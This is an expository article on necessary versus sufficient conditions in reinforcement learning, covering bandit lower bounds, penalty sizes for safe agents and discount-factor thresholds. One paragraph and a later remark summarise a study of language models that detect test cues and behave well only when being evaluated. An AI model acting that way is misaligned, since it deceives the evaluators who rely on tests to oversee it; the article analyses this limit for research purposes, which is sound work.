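# Necessary-condition results and what they tell designers of aligned agents

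## What a necessary condition says about an agent

Many theorems in reinforcement learning (in which a program learns to act from rewards), control theory and AI alignment (the study of how to make AI systems do what their designers want) show that an agent cannot have some desired property unless some quantity passes a bound. The quantity may be the size of the penalty for a forbidden act, the share of good behavior in the training data, or the number of times a person checks the agent's work. A designer who knows the bound knows that an agent that doesn't pass it will lack the property, but not whether an agent that passes it will have the property. Designers can easily mistake the bound for a guarantee of success when the theorem gives a specific number.

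### An agent and two slot machines

A player has two slot machines, A and B. Each pull pays a dollar or nothing. Machine A pays half the time and machine B pays 60 percent of the time, but the player doesn't know these odds and can learn about a machine only by pulling it. Researchers call this a two-armed bandit problem, after "one-armed bandit", an old nickname for a slot machine. The problem is simplified but useful. In *Introduction to Multi-Armed Bandits*, Slivkins (2019) traces it to medical trials, where each machine stands for a treatment and each pull for a patient.

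The agent is whatever chooses the actions, whether a person or a program. The reward is the number it receives after each action, here one dollar or zero. A policy is the agent's rule for choosing actions based on what it observes, and the rule may involve chance. "Always pull A" is a policy, and so is "pull each machine 50 times, then stay with the one that paid more."

The return is the total reward over the whole run. A thousand pulls of B have an expected return of $600, and a thousand pulls of A have $500. When a run has no fixed end, the sum can grow without limit, so theorists usually multiply each reward by a discount factor, a number between 0 and 1, once for every step of delay. With a factor of 0.9, a dollar one pull from now counts as 90 cents, and a dollar two pulls from now counts as 81. Pulling B forever is then worth 0.60/(1 − 0.9) = $6, and pulling A forever is worth $5.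 If the designers want B, the reward gap is the $1 difference. With a factor of 0.5, B is worth $1.20 and A is worth $1.00, so the gap shrinks to 20 cents.

Regret measures how much worse an agent does than a stated standard. For slot machines the usual standard is a player who pulls the best machine every time. An agent that pulls A 200 times out of 1,000 loses an expected 10 cents on each pull of A, so its regret is $20. D stands for the gap between the machines' average payouts per pull, which is 10 cents here.

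### Conditions and bounds

Suppose the designers want an agent that names the better machine at least 95 times in 100, whichever machine that is. Any such agent must pull at least once, because an agent that never pulls can only guess. Pulling at least once is therefore a necessary condition for this accuracy. Designers can use a necessary condition to rule out agents that fail it, but not to show that an agent that meets it has the property they want. An agent that pulls once may still name the wrong machine too often.

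A sufficient condition guarantees the property, though the property may also hold without it. When D is 10 cents, pulling each machine ten thousand times and naming the one that paid more is sufficient, but most of those pulls are unnecessary.

A lower bound is a proof that no method in a stated class can succeed with less than a given amount of a resource, so having at least that amount is a necessary condition for success. In the lecture slides *Multi-arm bandits*, Chi (2023) says lower bounds are useful because they establish the minimum amount needed and show how much room an existing algorithm has to improve. A lower bound is tight when some method in the class succeeds with that amount, either exactly or up to a constant factor.

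Many lower bounds are also worst-case results, so they hold for at least one problem in a class but not necessarily for the problem at hand. People who quote a theorem from memory tend to leave out both qualifications, "in a stated class" and "at least one problem."

### Two environments the agent cannot tell apart

The standard way to prove something about every possible agent, including agents nobody has thought of, is to build two environments in which different actions are right but which look nearly the same to the agent. The agent sees only its own record of pulls and payouts. If any given record is about as likely in one environment as in the other, the agent will give any particular answer about equally often in both, so it cannot be right most of the time in both. To succeed in both, it has to gather enough evidence to tell them apart.

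Slivkins works this through for a single coin. Suppose the coin lands heads with probability either 0.5 or 0.6, and a decision rule must name the right figure 99 percent of the time in either case. Then the rule must answer "0.6" at least 99 percent of the time for one coin and at most 1 percent of the time for the other, a difference of 98 percentage points. The proof limits how large that difference can be after T flips. It uses a measure of distance between two probability distributions p and q, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is the average of log(p/q) when the outcomes come from p. (Logarithms here are natural ones.) Write the biased coin's chance of heads as (1 + ε)/2, so that ε is 0.2. The argument has three steps:

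- One flip contributes a divergence of at most 2ε².
- Divergences add up over independent flips, so T flips contribute at most 2Tε².
- For any event, twice the squared difference between its two probabilities is at most the total divergence. The difference is therefore at most ε√T.

Setting 0.98 ≤ 0.2√T gives T ≥ 24.01, so any rule needs at least 25 flips. This holds for every rule because the proof doesn't depend on how the rule works. The bound is quite loose, since the best rule with a fixed number of flips, which counts heads, needs about 530. But the argument correctly shows that the number of flips must grow as one over the square of the gap, and Slivkins notes that this rate is also sufficient.

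For two slot machines, Kaufmann, Cappé and Garivier (2014), in *On the Complexity of Best-Arm Identification in Multi-Armed Bandit Models*, prove a sharper result that also shows the price of accuracy. They consider agents that may decide for themselves when to stop, and that must name the better machine with error probability at most e whatever the two averages are. For any such agent, and any alternative environment in which the other machine is better,

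n_A · K_A + n_B · K_B ≥ log(1/(2.4e)).

Here n_A and n_B are the average numbers of times the agent pulls machines A and B, and K_A and K_B are the divergences between each machine's payouts in the real environment and in the alternative. The left side is the evidence the agent can expect to collect against the alternative, and the right side is the evidence it needs.

The prover may now pick the alternative that makes evidence scarcest. With A at 50 cents and B at 60, the best choice is to slide both machines to the middle and let them just cross, so that A averages a hair above 55 cents and B a hair below. Each machine has moved by only D/2. For win-or-nothing machines with odds near one half, a shift of that size produces a divergence of about D²/2 per pull. Dividing gives

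average number of pulls ≥ (2/D²) · log(1/(2.4e)).

When payouts follow a bell curve with standard deviation s, Kaufmann and colleagues' bound has 8s² in place of the 2. The machines here have an s of about 0.5, so the two versions agree. Rounded, the formula gives these minimum average numbers of pulls:

| Gap D | 5% error | 1% error | 0.1% error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 cents | 420 | 750 | 1,200 |
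| 5 cents | 1,700 | 3,000 | 4,800 |
| 1 cent | 42,000 | 75,000 | 121,000 |

Halving the gap quadruples the number of pulls needed, while cutting the error rate fifty-fold, from 5 percent to 0.1 percent, less than triples it.

The bound is tight for very small error rates. In 1970 the statistician Herbert Robbins proposed a rule that pulls the machines in turn, keeps a running total of the difference in payouts, and stops when that total crosses a slowly rising threshold. Kaufmann and colleagues point out that the rule's average number of pulls approaches (8s²/D²) · log(1/e) as e goes to zero, which matches the lower bound. The match is poor at ordinary error rates. With D at 10 cents and e at 5 percent, the running total typically crosses the threshold after about 2,000 pulls, nearly five times the minimum in the table.

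The bound also depends on what information the agent starts with. Suppose its designers build in the two averages, 50 and 60 cents, but not which machine has which. This rules out the alternative in which both machines average near 55 cents. The only alternative left is that the two averages are swapped, which is much easier to detect. When the permitted error is small, a sequential test that Abraham Wald published in 1945 needs about a quarter as many pulls in this case. The minimum of 420 pulls therefore applies to agents that must handle any pair of averages, not to all agents.

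*Optimal Best Arm Identification with Fixed Confidence* (2016) credits a 1985 paper by Lai and Robbins with popularizing this style of proof for bandit problems. *Nearly Optimal Fixed-Confidence Best-Arm Identification with 1-Bit Feedback* (2026) still uses the same construction, for agents that receive one bit of information per pull.

The argument is strongest when the two environments produce exactly the same observations, because the gap is then effectively zero and no amount of data can tell them apart. Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment*, applies this case to the testing of large language models, the text-producing systems behind chatbots. If models can detect cues that they are being tested and act on them, a model that behaves well only in tests may give evaluators the same results as one that always behaves well. Observed compliance shows only that the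 model's policy is among those that comply under testing, and more tests of the same kind will not narrow that set. Santos-Grueiro calls this a conditional impossibility result, since it requires that the cues exist and that the model can use them. An evaluator who could remove the cues, or who had evidence other than behavior, would face a different problem.

### Four misreadings

The most common mistake is probably to treat a necessary condition as sufficient. An agent that makes 500 pulls meets the 420-pull bound, but if it made all 500 on machine A, it has learned nothing about B. The same mistake is possible in language-model testing, since on Santos-Grueiro's analysis a good benchmark score is necessary but not sufficient evidence of alignment. To turn a bound into a guarantee, someone has to show that a particular method works and state the assumptions it needs. Robbins's rule is such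 a method for slot machines, provided that the pulls are independent and the odds don't change.

People also make the opposite mistake of treating a sufficient threshold as the minimum. Hoeffding's inequality, a textbook limit on how far an average is likely to stray from its expected value, guarantees that 600 pulls, 300 on each machine, are enough for 5 percent error when the gap is known to be 10 cents. A direct calculation shows that about 270 in total are enough. The inequality gives a looser bound in exchange for a two-line proof, and many sufficient conditions are loose for the same reason. A designer who took 600 as the minimum would needlessly abandon a project with a budget of 300 pulls. It is easy to make the same mistake with theorems about how large a penalty must be, because the penalty used in a proof can be far larger than the penalty an agent needs.

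A worst-case result also shows only what some problem requires, not what every problem requires. Slivkins proves that for any algorithm choosing among K machines over T pulls, there is a problem on which its regret is at least of the order of √(KT). The proof makes the gap between machines proportional to √(K/T), just small enough that T pulls cannot reliably identify the best machine. As Slivkins remarks, regret could still be low on many or most other problems. *Finite time lower bounds for the two armed bandit problem* shows that, under fairly mild conditions on which machines are possible, random guessing achieves the best worst-case regret. Learning can still greatly reduce regret on particular problems. On the machines at 50 and 60 cents, a guesser loses $500 over 10,000 pulls, while the long-run formula for a good learning algorithm gives a loss of about $46.

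Slivkins explains that no interesting theorem can cover every problem and every agent at once, because the policy "always pull machine 1" is foolish yet has zero regret whenever machine 1 is the best. To get a bound that holds on each problem separately, theorists have to assume that the agent does tolerably well on all of them. Under that assumption, regret must eventually grow at least as fast as the logarithm of T, at a rate that depends on the gaps. Results outside slot machines need to be read with the same care. The claim in the title of *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program* (2026) does not rule out a rulebook that certifies a great many safe programs.

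A limit on one class of algorithms may not apply to others. Websites often compare two page layouts by showing both for a while and then committing to the winner. *On Explore-Then-Commit Strategies* (Garivier, Kaufmann and Lattimore, 2016) proves that for payouts with a standard deviation of one, any reasonable strategy of this kind must in the long run have regret of at least 4·log(T)/D. Strategies that never commit can reach half that, 2·log(T)/D. One such strategy adds a bonus to each option's average payout and picks the option with the highest total. The bonus is larger for options the agent has tried less.

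The differences grow when the agent knows the gap from the start. Garivier and colleagues find a best possible rate of 4·log(T)/D for a fixed trial period, log(T)/D for a trial period that ends when the data are clear enough, and log(T)/(2D) for a strategy that never commits. Each figure is a lower bound for its class, and the fixed trial period does eight times worse than the strategy that never commits.

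In simulations with a gap D of one fifth and 400,000 repetitions, when the agent did not know the gap, regret times D rose by about 2.98 for each unit of log(T) under explore-then-commit and by 1.59 under the strategy that keeps comparing. Both figures are below the theoretical 4 and 2, because those describe very long runs, but their ratio is close to the predicted 2. Slivkins gives a related result with a larger difference. An agent that fixes its exploration schedule in advance and learns nothing afterwards must have worst-case regret of the order of T^(2/3), while adaptive agents can keep it near √T. Over a million pulls, ignoring constants, that is 10,000 compared with 1,000.

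### Sorting impossibility results

Indistinguishability is one of several ways to prove that something cannot happen. Brcic and Yampolskiy (2021), in *Impossibility Results in AI*, survey the theorems that bear on artificial intelligence and sort them by mechanism into five groups:

- Deduction covers limits that follow from logic itself, such as the proof that no program can decide, for every program, whether it will ever halt.
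- Indistinguishability covers arguments like the one about the slot machines.
- Induction concerns what past cases can establish about new ones.
- Tradeoffs arise when several desirable properties cannot all hold together.
- Intractability means that a solution exists but takes more computation than anyone can supply.

*On the Limits of Support-Preserving Alignment and Bounded Filtering* (2026) describes newer work on alignment, including a tradeoff result from 2025. That result shows that, under realistic constraints on learning, no way of combining many people's preferences satisfies a set of natural fairness and independence axioms all at once.

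Brcic and Yampolskiy also find that some theorems don't apply widely because they are too specific or rest on implicit assumptions. The slot-machine bound, for example, holds only if the agent can learn about a machine only by pulling it. An agent that could open the cabinet and read the odds would need no pulls. The survey's general conclusion is that the deductive results rule out 100 percent guarantees of security. That limit is real but narrower than it may sound. In the slot-machine formula, too, an error rate of exactly zero would take infinitely many pulls, but for a 10-cent gap, an error rate of 1 percent requires a minimum of about 750.

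## How large a penalty must be to keep an agent safe

The agents at the slot machines lacked information, but even an agent that knows its environment perfectly can do something dangerous if that earns it more reward. The usual remedy is to subtract a penalty from the reward when the agent fails, for example when a robot falls over or a car hits something. Designers often pick the penalty's size by trial and error. For an agent that maximizes its return, there is usually a smallest penalty that works, and in simple cases designers can calculate it.

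### A penalty that arrives late

Suppose an agent can either do nothing, which earns zero, or take an unsafe act that earns g at once and costs a penalty p after T steps. With a discount factor γ, the unsafe act has a return of g − γ^T · p. An agent that maximizes its return reliably avoids the act only if this number is negative, which means

p > g/γ^T.

In this small problem the condition is both necessary and sufficient. The penalty needed depends heavily on the delay:

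| Delay in steps | Penalty needed at γ = 0.9 | Penalty needed at γ = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.9g | 1.1g |
| 50 | 194g | 1.7g |
| 100 | 38,000g | 2.7g |

For an agent with a discount factor of 0.9, a penalty of 100g is more than large enough at a delay of 10 steps but too small at 50, although the harm is the same. Designers could raise the discount factor instead, but that changes the agent's behavior everywhere, not only near the hazard.

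Real environments allow many unsafe plans, each with its own penalty threshold. To compute a plan's threshold, subtract the best safe plan's reward from the unsafe plan's reward before failure, then divide the difference by γ to the power of the delay. The minimum penalty is the largest threshold over all unsafe plans and all starting points. Any single unsafe plan therefore gives a necessary condition on the penalty, but a sufficient condition requires a bound that covers every unsafe plan, including those nobody has thought of.

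### States from which failure can still be avoided

In control theory, the viability kernel is the set of states from which some policy avoids failure forever. A car moving too fast to stop before it hits a pedestrian has already left the kernel, even though it hasn't hit anyone yet. To stay safe, an agent has to turn back at the kernel's edge, when the penalty is still in the future and therefore discounted.

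Massiani, Heim and colleagues (2021), in *Safe Value Functions*, prove that a finite penalty is always enough if there is an upper limit on the time between leaving the kernel and failing. They assume bounded rewards and an environment without randomness. In discrete time, with T_f as the limit on the number of steps, the proof goes roughly like this:

- Outside the kernel, the agent can at best collect the highest reward available there and fail as late as possible. Its return is at most R(1 + γ + … + γ^T_f) − γ^T_f · p, where R is that highest reward.
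- Inside the kernel, an agent that stays safe never pays the penalty. Its return is at least some worst value V_min, whatever p is.
- Raising p pushes the first figure down without limit and leaves the second alone, so beyond some finite p every way out of the kernel is worse than staying in.

Solving for p gives a threshold:

p* = [R · (1 − γ^(T_f+1))/(1 − γ) + (r_out − r_in)/γ − V_min] / γ^T_f.

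Here r_out is the highest reward for any step that ends outside the kernel, and r_in is the lowest reward for any step that ends inside it. Every penalty above p* keeps the agent safe. It also leaves the agent with the best safe policy, because a policy that never fails doesn't incur the penalty.

This threshold is sufficient, but in general it is only an upper bound on the minimum penalty, because the formula compares the best unsafe state with the worst safe one even if no agent ever has to choose between them. In the simple problem above, with a gain of 1, a factor of 0.9 and failure 10 steps after the act, the formula gives 2.9, which is the true minimum. Suppose the problem also includes a safe, sealed room, cut off from the hazard, in which an agent loses 1 on every step forever. The minimum is still 2.9 because the dangerous choice is unchanged. But V_min drops to −10, r_in drops to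 −1, and p* rises to about 31.5, eleven times the minimum.

The proof depends on the limit on time to failure. If an agent can delay an inevitable failure for arbitrarily long, γ^T shrinks toward zero and there may be no finite penalty that works. Massiani and colleagues note that many standard smooth models of motion allow such delays. They consider this a flaw in the models, since real systems don't fail this way, and suggest approximating these models with ones that limit the time to failure.

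### A robot on a shelf and a satellite in orbit

The first example is a robot on a shelf one unit long, moving at 0.2 units per unit of time. Its reward is deliberately perverse. The robot receives −1 per unit of time while on the shelf, except at the far end, where it receives 0. If it drives off the ledge, it receives 1 per unit of time while falling and then breaks. Time is continuous, and a reward delayed by t is weighted by e^(−t).

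From the ledge, driving to the far end takes 5 units of time and returns −(1 − e^(−5)), or about −0.99. Falling for one unit of time returns 0.63 − 0.37p. The robot therefore stays on the shelf only if p exceeds about 4.4, or about 295 if the fall takes 5 units of time. The general formula is exact in this example because the worst place on the shelf is also the place where the robot can fall off.

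As a robot becomes more patient, the penalty needed to keep it safe first decreases and then increases. Suppose the fall takes one unit of time and a reward delayed by t has weight e^(−t/τ), so a larger τ means more patience. The penalty needed is about 27 at τ = 0.25 and about 4.2 at τ = 1.5, then rises toward 6 as τ grows. This happens because a more patient robot gives more weight both to the penalty and to the losses it must accept on the way to the far end.

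The second example is a simulated satellite that fails by crashing or by drifting out of radio range. The task is to hold a certain distance from the planet. Massiani and colleagues computed the best policy on a grid of distances and speeds, with a discount factor of 0.6, for several rewards:

- With a reward of 1 at the target state and 0 elsewhere, any positive penalty is enough.
- With a reward of 1 for being near the right distance at any speed, the penalty has to be 111. The satellite can collect this reward while moving too fast to be saved.
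- With a cost for high speed and for using the thruster, the penalty has to be 136, because safe states now have low returns.

Designers usually add such extra rewards to make learning easier, but here they raised the required penalty by two orders of magnitude. Rewards that are positive only inside the kernel, or negative only outside it, never raise the required penalty. Engineers rarely know the kernel exactly, though they sometimes know roughly where it lies. By the same analysis, it is better to penalize the earlier of two linked failures, because that shortens the delay.

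### A threshold from the range of rewards

The formula for p* needs V_min, which a designer usually can't compute. Thomas, Luo and Ma (2022), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning by Imagining the Near Future*, give a condition that needs only the lowest and highest rewards, the discount factor, and a limit H on the number of steps between an irrecoverable state and the violation. In their setup an agent that reaches an unsafe state stays there and pays C on every step forever. An unsafe plan then earns at most r_max for H steps before the payments start, while a safe plan earns at least r_min forever. The safe plan wins if

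C > (r_max − r_min)/γ^H − r_max.

With rewards between 0 and 1, a discount factor of 0.99 and H = 10, the condition requires C to exceed about 0.106. This is much smaller than the shelf robot's 4.4, but the agent incurs the penalty on every step, which has the same effect as a single penalty of C/(1 − γ), about 10.6. Thresholds from different papers need this conversion before they can be compared. The condition is again sufficient but not necessary, because it compares the best conceivable unsafe plan with the worst conceivable safe one.

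Thomas and colleagues built a training algorithm on this result. The algorithm learns several neural-network models of the environment, uses them to simulate 10 steps ahead, and recomputes the penalty C as it sees new rewards. The agent can therefore learn from penalties in simulation before it encounters the real hazard. On four simulated walking and running robots, the algorithm earned similar or better returns than several safe-learning methods that don't plan ahead, and it committed far fewer safety violations.

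The algorithm Thomas and colleagues tested didn't reach zero violations, and their theory doesn't imply that it should. Their theorem for learned models assumes that the predicted next states always include the true one and that the agent plans for the worst of them. The algorithm instead averages over its models, because planning for the worst case seemed to make the agent too cautious to explore. When they fixed the penalty C by hand, larger values produced fewer violations but slower learning.

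### When harm is a matter of chance

If an unsafe act leads to harm with probability q, the expected penalty is only q times the full penalty, and the threshold becomes g/(q · γ^T). This threshold is very large for rare accidents. Suppose a completed car trip is worth 1, a crash carries a penalty of p, and staying parked is worth nothing. If the car would crash once in 10,000 trips, p must be at least 9,999 to keep it parked.

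Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021), in *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, ran this kind of check on published reward functions for self-driving cars. Of the nine that allowed the calculation, seven gave a higher return to crashing halfway through a drive than to staying parked. They also calculated the crash rate at which driving and staying parked have equal returns under each reward function. None of the nine required safer driving than their rough estimate for a drunk 16- or 17-year-old in the US. Even under the strictest, a policy that crashes 2,000 times as often as that teenager would score higher than staying parked. The pattern holds without the one reward function designed for a racing game, where real-world standards don't apply. Because these penalties fail a necessary condition, better training can't fix them.

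Designers have a practical reason to set penalties this low. Early in training every policy crashes a lot, and with a realistic penalty the agent may learn not to move. Knox and colleagues accept that this happens and suggest either starting from a policy that already drives fairly well or starting with a small penalty and gradually raising it to its true value.

In some environments no policy avoids failure with certainty, and the most that designers can ask for is the lowest possible probability of failure. Nangue Tasse, Love and colleagues (2023), in *ROSARL*, propose a penalty for this case, without discounting:

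penalty = (r_max − r_min) · D/K.

D is the longest average episode length under any policy. K, called controllability, measures how much the agent's choice of policy affects its chance of ending safely. In one example, a short chain of states, the safe route takes two steps with a penalty of 1 each, and the unsafe state is one step away. If the penalty for entering the unsafe state is less than 2, the agent goes there because its total penalty is smaller. When actions misfire with probability x, K falls to 1 − 2x. The factor 1/K is then 2 at x = 0.25 and 50 at x = 0.49, so the penalty must be much larger when the agent has little control over events.

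The formula is better read as a worst-case result, giving a sufficient penalty that is necessary only for some rewards. Nangue Tasse and colleagues go too far when they present it as an exact threshold, with every smaller penalty unsafe whatever the task's rewards are. If the agent lost no reward by taking the safe route, and the range of rewards stayed the same, it would take that route under any positive penalty. D and K are hard to estimate in practice, so the paper's algorithm uses the gap between the highest and lowest values the agent has estimated so far, and updates the penalty during training. In the paper's test on a small grid with lava, agents failed more often when the penalty was too small and learned more slowly when it was large.

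Thomas and colleagues also sketch an extension to random environments, but it doesn't give a usable value for the penalty C. The required C has qγ^H − p in its denominator, where p is now the level of risk that counts as unsafe and q is the chance that a violation follows within H steps. They note that q can't exceed p, which makes the denominator negative, so no positive penalty satisfies the inequality.

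### Where a big penalty is not enough

The theorem in *Safe Value Functions* supports the claim that a big enough penalty makes the agent safe, but only for an exactly optimal agent in an environment without randomness, when the aim is to never fail.

The claim needs changing if designers allow some risk. Massiani and colleagues give an example with a discount factor of 0.1. An agent takes an unsafe action with probability θ, which gives it a return of 0.1θ and a discounted risk of 0.1θ. The designers allow a risk of 0.01, so the best permitted policy takes the unsafe action 10 percent of the time. With a penalty p, the agent maximizes 0.1θ(1 − 0.1p). It always takes the unsafe action if p is below 10 and never takes it if p is above 10. At exactly 10, every θ has the same return, so the agent might choose any of them. No penalty makes 10 percent its unique choice. A penalty above 10 keeps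 this agent within the limit but gives up return that the designers were willing to allow.

Giving the agent more information can partly repair this. *Solving Richly Constrained Reinforcement Learning through State Augmentation and Reward Penalties* (2023) adds information to the agent's state for handling the constraints. A finite penalty weight then guarantees that the chance of exceeding a cost limit stays within an allowed probability. The weight is inversely proportional to that probability, so cutting the probability from 1 percent to 0.1 percent multiplies the weight by ten. This weight is also a sufficient one, and it guarantees that the policy is permitted, but not that it is the best one.

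Many popular training algorithms also reward the agent for keeping its choices random, which helps it explore, and the size of this bonus depends on a number called the temperature. Such an agent gives every action some probability, so no finite penalty reduces the probability of an unsafe action to zero. In the simple problem with a gain of 1, a delay of 10 steps and a discount factor of 0.9, a penalty above 2.9 makes the safe choice more likely than the unsafe one. To bring the probability of the unsafe choice below one in a thousand, the penalty must be about 4.9 at a temperature of 0.1 and about 23 at a temperature of 1.

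Massiani, von Rohr and colleagues (2025) prove the general version in *Viability of Future Actions*. A large enough finite penalty makes each unsafe action as improbable as designers like, and above some finite threshold the agent's most likely action is always safe. This is useful because people often deploy only the most likely action once training ends. In their experiments, simulated pendulums and hopping robots trained with more randomness (at higher temperatures) kept farther from failure and withstood more disturbance, though some of the hopping robots learned to stand still.

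A more serious gap is that the proof in *Safe Value Functions* does not cover neural networks. It relies on the penalty lowering values outside the viability kernel without changing those inside it. A neural network shares its parameters across all states, so changing its estimate for one state shifts its estimates for others. Massiani and colleagues say it is an open question whether a finite penalty still guarantees safety in this case. They also cite a benchmark in which penalty methods found useful controllers that met their constraints and outperformed an algorithm designed for constraints, so the method can work well without a guarantee.

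*CSPO* (2026) warns that large penalty weights make the training signal noisier and can leave the agent too cautious. So although a larger penalty never hurts in theory, the best choice in practice is probably the smallest one that is clearly sufficient.

No penalty can make an agent safe if no safe policy exists. *The Weakest Link* (2026), on training language models to reason under a cost limit, lets the penalty grow without bound and proves that the resulting policy almost surely respects the limit, provided that some policy can. If none can, every policy has a return of minus infinity and the guarantee does not apply. To check this before training, the paper suggests collecting correct answers from a model trained by imitation and setting the limit at a level that most of them already meet.

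### Penalties against constraints

Designers can also state the limit directly and let an algorithm set the penalty weight. The standard formal version is a constrained Markov decision process, in which the agent maximizes its return while keeping the expected total of some cost below a threshold. Most methods still subtract the cost times a weight, called a Lagrange multiplier, but they raise the weight when the agent exceeds the threshold and lower it when the agent is below it.

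In *Direct Behavior Specification via Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, Roy, Girgis and colleagues (2021) found that suitable penalty weights became harder to find as they added requirements. Their agent had to reach a goal while looking at a marker 90 percent of the time, staying off forbidden ground 99 percent of the time and keeping its energy up 99 percent of the time. They tried seven penalty weights for each requirement, from a tenth to ten times the scale of the main reward. With only the marker requirement, every weight produced a policy that met it, and many of those policies also did the task well. With the first two requirements, 2 of 49 training runs produced a policy that met both and did the task well. With all three, none of the 343 runs produced a policy that met every requirement and did the task well.

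That is good evidence against searching for weights by hand, but it doesn't prove that no combination works, since the grid was coarse and training is imperfect. *State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues, 2021) does give an example in which no fixed weighting of the rewards produces the desired policy. Its solution is to add the current multipliers to the agent's observations, so that the agent can behave differently as the multipliers change.

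*Central Path Proximal Policy Optimization* (2025) proves that when the objective is concave and the constraint convex, a penalty proportional to the violation gives exactly the constrained solution once its weight exceeds the ideal multiplier. The shape of the penalty matters. Suppose an agent picks a number x between −1 and 1, wants it as large as possible, and may not go above zero. The ideal multiplier is 1, and a penalty of 2x on positive values makes the agent choose exactly zero. A squared penalty of 50x² makes it choose 0.01, and any finite weight on the square leaves some violation. Problems with neural networks are usually not convex, so this result is more useful for choosing the form of a penalty than for computing one.

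Other recent work on choosing the weight is mostly empirical:

- In a grid world with holes, *Global Optimality for Constrained Exploration via Penalty Regularization* (2026) found that a smaller cost for falling in required a larger weight, roughly in inverse proportion. A weight copied from another project therefore means little without the cost it multiplies.
- *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection* (2025) found that a simulated quadrotor needed high weights, while a navigation task with an obstacle between start and goal trained best with a low one.
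- *Incentivizing Safer Actions in Policy Optimization for Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2025) replaces the fixed penalty with a bonus inside the safe region that gradually turns into a penalty as the agent crosses the boundary.

*A Unified Bellman Operator for Safety-Critical Reinforcement Learning* (Rao, Jayanth and colleagues, 2026) points out that the usual constraint methods limit only the expected cost, so an agent can satisfy the constraint on average and still fail badly on some runs. *FAITH* (2026) describes a second problem, which affects both penalties and multipliers. Safety and performance compete within the same optimization, and an update that improves safety can undo progress on the task.

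Both problems have led researchers to move safety out of the weighted sum. Rao and colleagues cap the value the agent can assign to a plan at a separate estimate of how safe the plan is, so extra task reward can't make up for danger. In theory the resulting policy always stays safe, and with neural networks they report violations near zero.

Yun, Li and Azizan (2026), in *Provably Safe, Yet Scalable Reinforcement Learning*, replace any action that might be unsafe with the nearest action that keeps a route back to safety open. On a lane-keeping task and a quadrotor with a 10-dimensional state, their agents were safe in 100 percent of tests and outperformed every baseline. The safety guarantee holds however the agent weighs its rewards, but the designers must know the system's dynamics exactly and supply a small region that they have already proved safe.

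## How much an agent must care about the future

In the last section, later penalties had less effect because the agent discounted them. An agent discounts later rewards in the same way, so it will work toward them only if its discount factor is high enough. How high depends on the problem, and raising the discount factor can also make it worthwhile for an agent to do things that designers don't want.

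### One dollar now or ten cents forever

Suppose an agent can choose between a reward of 1 now and a reward of 0.1 on every step forever, starting with the next step. With a discount factor γ, the stream is worth 0.1 · γ/(1 − γ). This is more than 1 only if γ exceeds 1/1.1, or about 0.909. If the stream pays 0.01 per step, γ must exceed 1/1.01, or about 0.990.

The condition is necessary and sufficient for either problem alone, but no fixed discount factor works for every problem of this kind. Whatever γ the designers choose, the agent takes the stream over the single reward only if the stream gives more than (1 − γ)/γ per step, a threshold that works like an interest rate. An agent with a γ of 0.99 turns down a stream of 0.01 per step, although that stream would add up to the single reward after 100 steps and then continue.

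Designers can't set γ to 1, because an endless sum of rewards may then be infinite. Values close to 1 also take more computing time. Allamigeon, Gaubert and colleagues (2026) note in *Sharper Bounds on the Thresholds for Sensitive and Blackwell Optimality* that the known bounds on computing time grow roughly with 1/(1 − γ) when the environment is known, and with the cube of 1/(1 − γ) for some methods that learn from experience. Raising γ from 0.9 to 0.99 multiplies the first bound by about 10 and the second by about 1,000.

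### The Blackwell discount factor

In 1962 the statistician David Blackwell studied a standard that doesn't depend on any particular discount factor. A policy is Blackwell-optimal if it is optimal for every discount factor sufficiently close to 1. Every environment with finitely many states and actions has at least one such policy. It is enough to compare policies that fix one action for each state, and there are finitely many of these. Each one's value is a ratio of two polynomials in the discount factor γ, so the values of any two either coincide everywhere or cross finitely many times. Above the last crossing, the ranking of the policies stays the same.

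*Reducing Blackwell and Average Optimality to Discounted MDPs* (Grand-Clément and Petrik, 2023) defines the Blackwell discount factor as the smallest number above which the optimal policies are exactly the Blackwell-optimal ones. (An MDP, or Markov decision process, is the standard model of an environment with states, actions and rewards.) In the problem with 0.1 per step, the Blackwell discount factor is 0.909.

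A discount factor above this number is sufficient for a Blackwell-optimal policy but not necessary, because a lower one may happen to give the same policy. Grand-Clément and Petrik's example has three options. Option A gives a reward of 1 immediately. Option B gives a reward of 6 after one step and −8 after two. Option C gives a reward of 8/3 after one step and −16/9 after two.

| Discount factor | Value of A | Value of B | Value of C | Best |
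|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1 | 0.52 | 0.25 | A |
| 0.4 | 1 | 1.12 | 0.78 | B |
| 0.6 | 1 | 0.72 | 0.96 | A |
| 0.75 | 1 | 0 | 1 | A and C |
| 0.9 | 1 | −1.08 | 0.96 | A |

Option A is Blackwell-optimal, and the Blackwell discount factor is 0.75. A very short-sighted agent also picks A, but making it somewhat more patient leads it to the wrong choice. Grand-Clément and Petrik prove that which of two policies is better can change any number of times as the discount factor rises, so designers who test an agent at a few discount factors can't safely infer what it would do at others.

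A is optimal at every discount factor from 0.5 up, but an algorithm run at 0.75 may return C, because C is tied with A there. Grand-Clément and Petrik point to earlier papers that mistakenly treat a threshold of this kind as a guarantee against this.

To use the Blackwell discount factor without first solving the problem, designers need an upper bound on it. Grand-Clément and Petrik prove that it is less than 1 − η, where

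η = 1/(2 · N^(N/2+2) · (L+1)^N), with N = 2n − 1 and L = 2n · r · m^(2n) · 4^n.

Here n is the number of states, m is a common denominator for all the probabilities and rewards, and r is the largest numerator among the rewards, ignoring signs. In the proof, every crossing point is a root of a polynomial with whole-number coefficients that also has a root at 1. Two different roots of such a polynomial can't be arbitrarily close together, so the last crossing must be at least some minimum distance below 1.

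In 2026 Allamigeon and colleagues published a much sharper bound. They showed that it is enough to compare policies that differ in a single state, which leads to smaller polynomials. With whole-number rewards no larger than W, and M as the common denominator of the probabilities, any discount factor whose interest rate (1 − γ)/γ is below

1/(4 · W · M^(n−1) · C)

is high enough. C is the number of ways to choose half of n + 1 items, rounding down.

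The choice between 1 now and 0.1 per step has three states, no randomness, and rewards that scale to 10 and 1. The new bound is 240/241, or about 0.996. The 2023 bound is about 4 × 10⁻²² below 1, too close to 1 for ordinary computer arithmetic to distinguish. The true threshold is 0.909, so the new bound is still loose, but a designer could use it.

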